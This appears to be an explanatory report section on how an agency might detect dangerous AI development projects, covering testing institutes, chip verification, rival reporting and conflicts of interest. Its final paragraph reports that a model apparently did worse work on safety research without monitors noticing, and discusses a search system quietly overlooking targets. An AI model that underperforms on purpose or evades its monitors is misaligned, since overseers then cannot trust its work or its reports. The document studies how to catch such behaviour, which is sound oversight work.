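The agency lists 500 data centres around the world that are large enough. Unknown to the agency, five of them house projects that are carelessly building the same ability. The agency's AI systems flag 90% of the dangerous sites and 8% of the harmless ones. Its staff then ask the owners and suppliers of the flagged sites to explain, and they inspect the sites that still look suspicious and test their models. Each of these two steps keeps 90% of the remaining dangerous sites on the list. The explanations clear 80% of the harmless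 sites that were flagged, and the inspections clear 95% of the rest.

| Stage | Dangerous sites on the list | Harmless sites on the list | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| After the AI search | 4.5 | 40 | 10% |
| After explanations | 4.1 | 8 | 34% |
| After inspection and testing | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |

The AI search is fairly accurate, but dangerous projects are so rare that a government acting on the search alone would be wrong nine times out of ten. The final list is mostly right, but on average it leaves out more than one of the five dangerous projects.

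One of the flagged sites belongs to Basalt, an imaginary company. The site's electricity use jumped in March and has stayed level day and night, which suggests training, since power use for serving customers usually rises and falls with demand. Basalt's security researchers have also stopped publishing. Either sign could be a false alarm, because weather models and video generators also need long training runs, and companies often stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

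Basalt says that it is training a video model. But a supplier confirms that it sold Basalt millions of simulated networks, which a video model wouldn't need. The networks might still be for a defensive product, so the agency asks to test the model. Basalt refuses, and the agency takes its evidence to Basalt's government, which has the legal power to require a test.

The model breaks into most of the test networks. The agency repeats the test with private tasks in case Basalt trained on the public ones, and gets the same result. It also finds that the model helps with almost any attack a user requests. The agency recommends that the government block the release until Basalt adds safeguards, and that the owners of important software get access to Magma's model to repair their systems. This has taken four of the six months.

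### Testing institutes

The nearest real equivalents to the agency are the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often remove a model's safeguards first so testers can see everything it can do, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

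These agreements let a government examine a developer's models with the developer's consent, but they don't track anyone else. The six signers of the White House accord also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but each auditor looks only at the company that hired it.

The institutes have also tested models from developers that have no such agreements. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July, before the weights were due.

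Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

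Comparing Kimi K3 with American developers' models showed how far it was from the frontier. Without that comparison, it would have been hard to say whether 17 steps was alarming. In April, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* similarly estimated that DeepSeek's model, also Chinese, was about eight months behind the frontier. But the institutes could test these models only because their developers had made them available, so this testing would not have found a secret project.

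Developers have also tested their rivals' models. In August 2025, OpenAI evaluated two Claude models and Anthropic evaluated four of OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Both companies had agreed to the tests, however.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, before it was generally available. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

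By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Verifying each flaw, reporting it to whoever maintained the software, and getting a repair installed had become harder than finding it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need similar tools, so its roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of those. But the partners maintain software that many others use, so the benefit extends beyond them.

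In September, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Early access protects against dangerous projects without helping anyone find them. Repairing a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it, including the ones that the agency in the example missed.

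### The cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies are moving their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

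This is the clearest real case of a developer's private knowledge leading to official action. Three days before the statement, US security agencies had called on government and industry to upgrade quickly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) described the discoveries as a "significant threat". The White House said the next day that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two descriptions are compatible, but the owner of an ordinary company can learn little from them about how quickly to act.

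The warning was about mathematics that everyone uses and didn't identify any other AI project, but it implied that other developers' models might soon find the same weaknesses.

### Checking chips directly

Proposals to build checks into chips come closest to tracking uncooperative projects. In one proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay. The check also can't show who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

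Checking what chips are used for is harder. Chips could record their work, and inspectors could repeat a random sample of it to see whether it matches the training run the developer declared. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre were secretly doing something else, checking 300 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time, assuming the records were honest. Karnofsky also imagines chips that others could monitor or even shut down, with rivals granting each other access, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly observation aircraft over one another's territory.

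These checks would miss the many chips already sold without such features. A leading developer could test the checks in its own data centres first, which would show whether they work and whether they leak trade secrets.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Does it track other projects? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing agreements | Models that developers hand over | No |
| AISI and CAISI tests of Chinese models | Models already available to the public | Yes, but only after release |
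| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange | Each other's models | Yes, by consent |
| Early access to Mythos | Flaws in the partners' software | No |
| Companies' threat reports | Misuse of their own models | Only when a rival is the one misusing them |
| The cryptography statement | Weaknesses in widely used mathematics | No |
| Audits under the White House accord | The signers' own models | No |
| Checks built into chips | Where chips are and what they do | They could, if governments required them |

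Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies distilled its models is the main example of rivals appearing in a company's own misuse data. No existing arrangement would reliably find a dangerous project before it finished training.

### When a company reports on its rivals

A company that reports a competitor's project as dangerous may get that project delayed and gain customers as a result. Even an honest company is likely to be suspicious of its rivals. An agency should therefore give such reports less weight than a neutral inspector's.

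Suppose 10% of undeclared projects are dangerous. If a company reports 80% of the dangerous projects and 40% of the safe ones, only 18% of the projects it reports will be dangerous. If an inspector reports 80% of the dangerous projects but only 5% of the safe ones, that share rises to 64%. The company's report is therefore a reason to investigate a project further, but a poor reason to shut it down.

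Reports are easiest to trust when others can check them. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to check, because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES attack was harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right thing.

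Claims about a rival's carelessness are rarely so easy to check. The agency could repeat the tests itself and keep a record of how often each company's reports have been right. It could also give more weight to reports that go against a company's interests. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, which makes its criticism of other OpenAI models more believable.

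### Warnings that help other developers

Warning people about a danger can also show them how to cause it. Karnofsky therefore suggests selective information sharing, in which Magma would publish its safety methods but show some demonstrations of dangerous abilities only to governments and cautious developers.

Anthropic's handling of its cryptographic findings roughly fits this pattern. It published the attacks in July because they affected no systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The later weaknesses affect systems people rely on, so Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, which might have helped others judge how capable a model must be to find such weaknesses.

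But every other developer still learns from the statement that a model can find such weaknesses. The companies reply that defenders need time and that stopping legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good argument for warning people to upgrade, which they can do without knowing the details. It is weaker for dangers that can't be fixed quickly, such as a new way to make a pathogen, because a public warning might help attackers more than defenders.

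Secrecy also makes a warning harder to check. Outside cryptographers can test the July results but have to take the December ones on trust. And someone has to decide which developers are cautious enough to see sensitive findings. The agency would be better placed to do this than Magma, which would have an obvious interest in leaving out its strongest competitor.

### Tools for repression

An AI system that can find a hidden data centre from power records, job advertisements and network traffic could also identify a journalist's sources. A government might set up such a system to watch AI developers and later use it on its critics.

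The agency can limit this risk by collecting only data about chips, buildings and electricity. A large training run is an industrial project, so the agency can find one without reading anyone's private messages. This protection gets weaker over time. If developing a dangerous ability eventually takes only a few hundred chips, the agency would have to watch universities and small firms too, and would be under pressure to collect more personal data.

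Amodei proposes limiting a government's legal power to block a model to the four specific risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. Under that rule, Basalt could use a strong model to look for mistakes in the analysis that flagged it. These proposals would help in a country with independent courts but offer little protection where the government controls the courts.

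The search's accuracy also matters, since a false alarm could lead to a raid on an innocent company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence. An agency that followed this principle would have to show a court the records behind each alert.

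### When a government races in response

Karnofsky worries that government officials who are warned about a dangerous new AI ability could decide to deploy the most advanced AI possible before their rivals do. He thinks whoever approaches them should already have a strong relationship with them and a good idea of how they will respond.

Developers sometimes encourage this reaction. When Anthropic announced Mythos's cyber abilities, it said they were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology" (quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*). Anthropic may well believe this, but it also asked for help with a shared danger in the same announcement, and a Chinese official could reasonably pay more attention to the argument for staying ahead of rivals.

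By May, the US government was considering a mandatory review of models before release, reportedly because of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It later imposed the licence rule that led Anthropic to switch Mythos and Fable off for everyone. The Trump administration also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AISI, then reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

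A warning is less likely to start a race if it gives governments something useful to do other than build the same system. The cryptography warning came with a clear instruction to move to new standards, which makes a country safer without threatening anyone. Warning several governments together would also help, because none of them would have to wonder what the others had learned. An international agency could do this more easily than an American company, which needs to stay on good terms with the US government. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' statement suggests they are continuing it.

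### Depending on the company it oversees

An agency that gets its forecasts, tests and AI systems from Magma may find it hard to criticise Magma. The company could threaten to withdraw its help, or design tests that its own models pass. CAISI already depends on voluntary agreements, and Tom's Hardware reported in May that CAISI had no permanent legal standing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government's voluntary framework for testing models was still unpublished in September, weeks after officials had finalised it. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether it was too favourable to the companies.

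Finding independent experts is also difficult, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic shares to lead CAISI but lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. An agency can therefore lose its independence to politicians as well as to companies.

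Legal powers and a secure budget would help with both problems. The agency could also buy AI from several developers and use one company's models to examine another's. Amodei suggests that private evaluators could do much of the testing if the government licensed and inspected them, though they would also need protection from pressure by the companies they test.

Using the leader's AI to study its rivals also creates a confidentiality problem. If Magma's system reads Basalt's files on Magma's computers, Magma might learn Basalt's secrets, and Basalt will be even less willing to cooperate. The agency could run the system on its own computers, but then it would hold a copy of Magma's weights and need to protect them as well as Magma does. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit,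 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work well enough, an inspector could answer a specific question without seeing the rest of a company's files.

The agency would also need to know whether Magma's system was searching for dangerous projects as well as it could. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice when Astra did worse work on safety research, and a system that quietly overlooked certain projects could be as hard to catch. The agency could hide records of invented projects in the data and count how many the system finds. It could also run two systems from different developers. If each missed 20% of dangerous projects independently, both would miss only 4%. But developers train their models in similar ways, so both might well miss the same projects.
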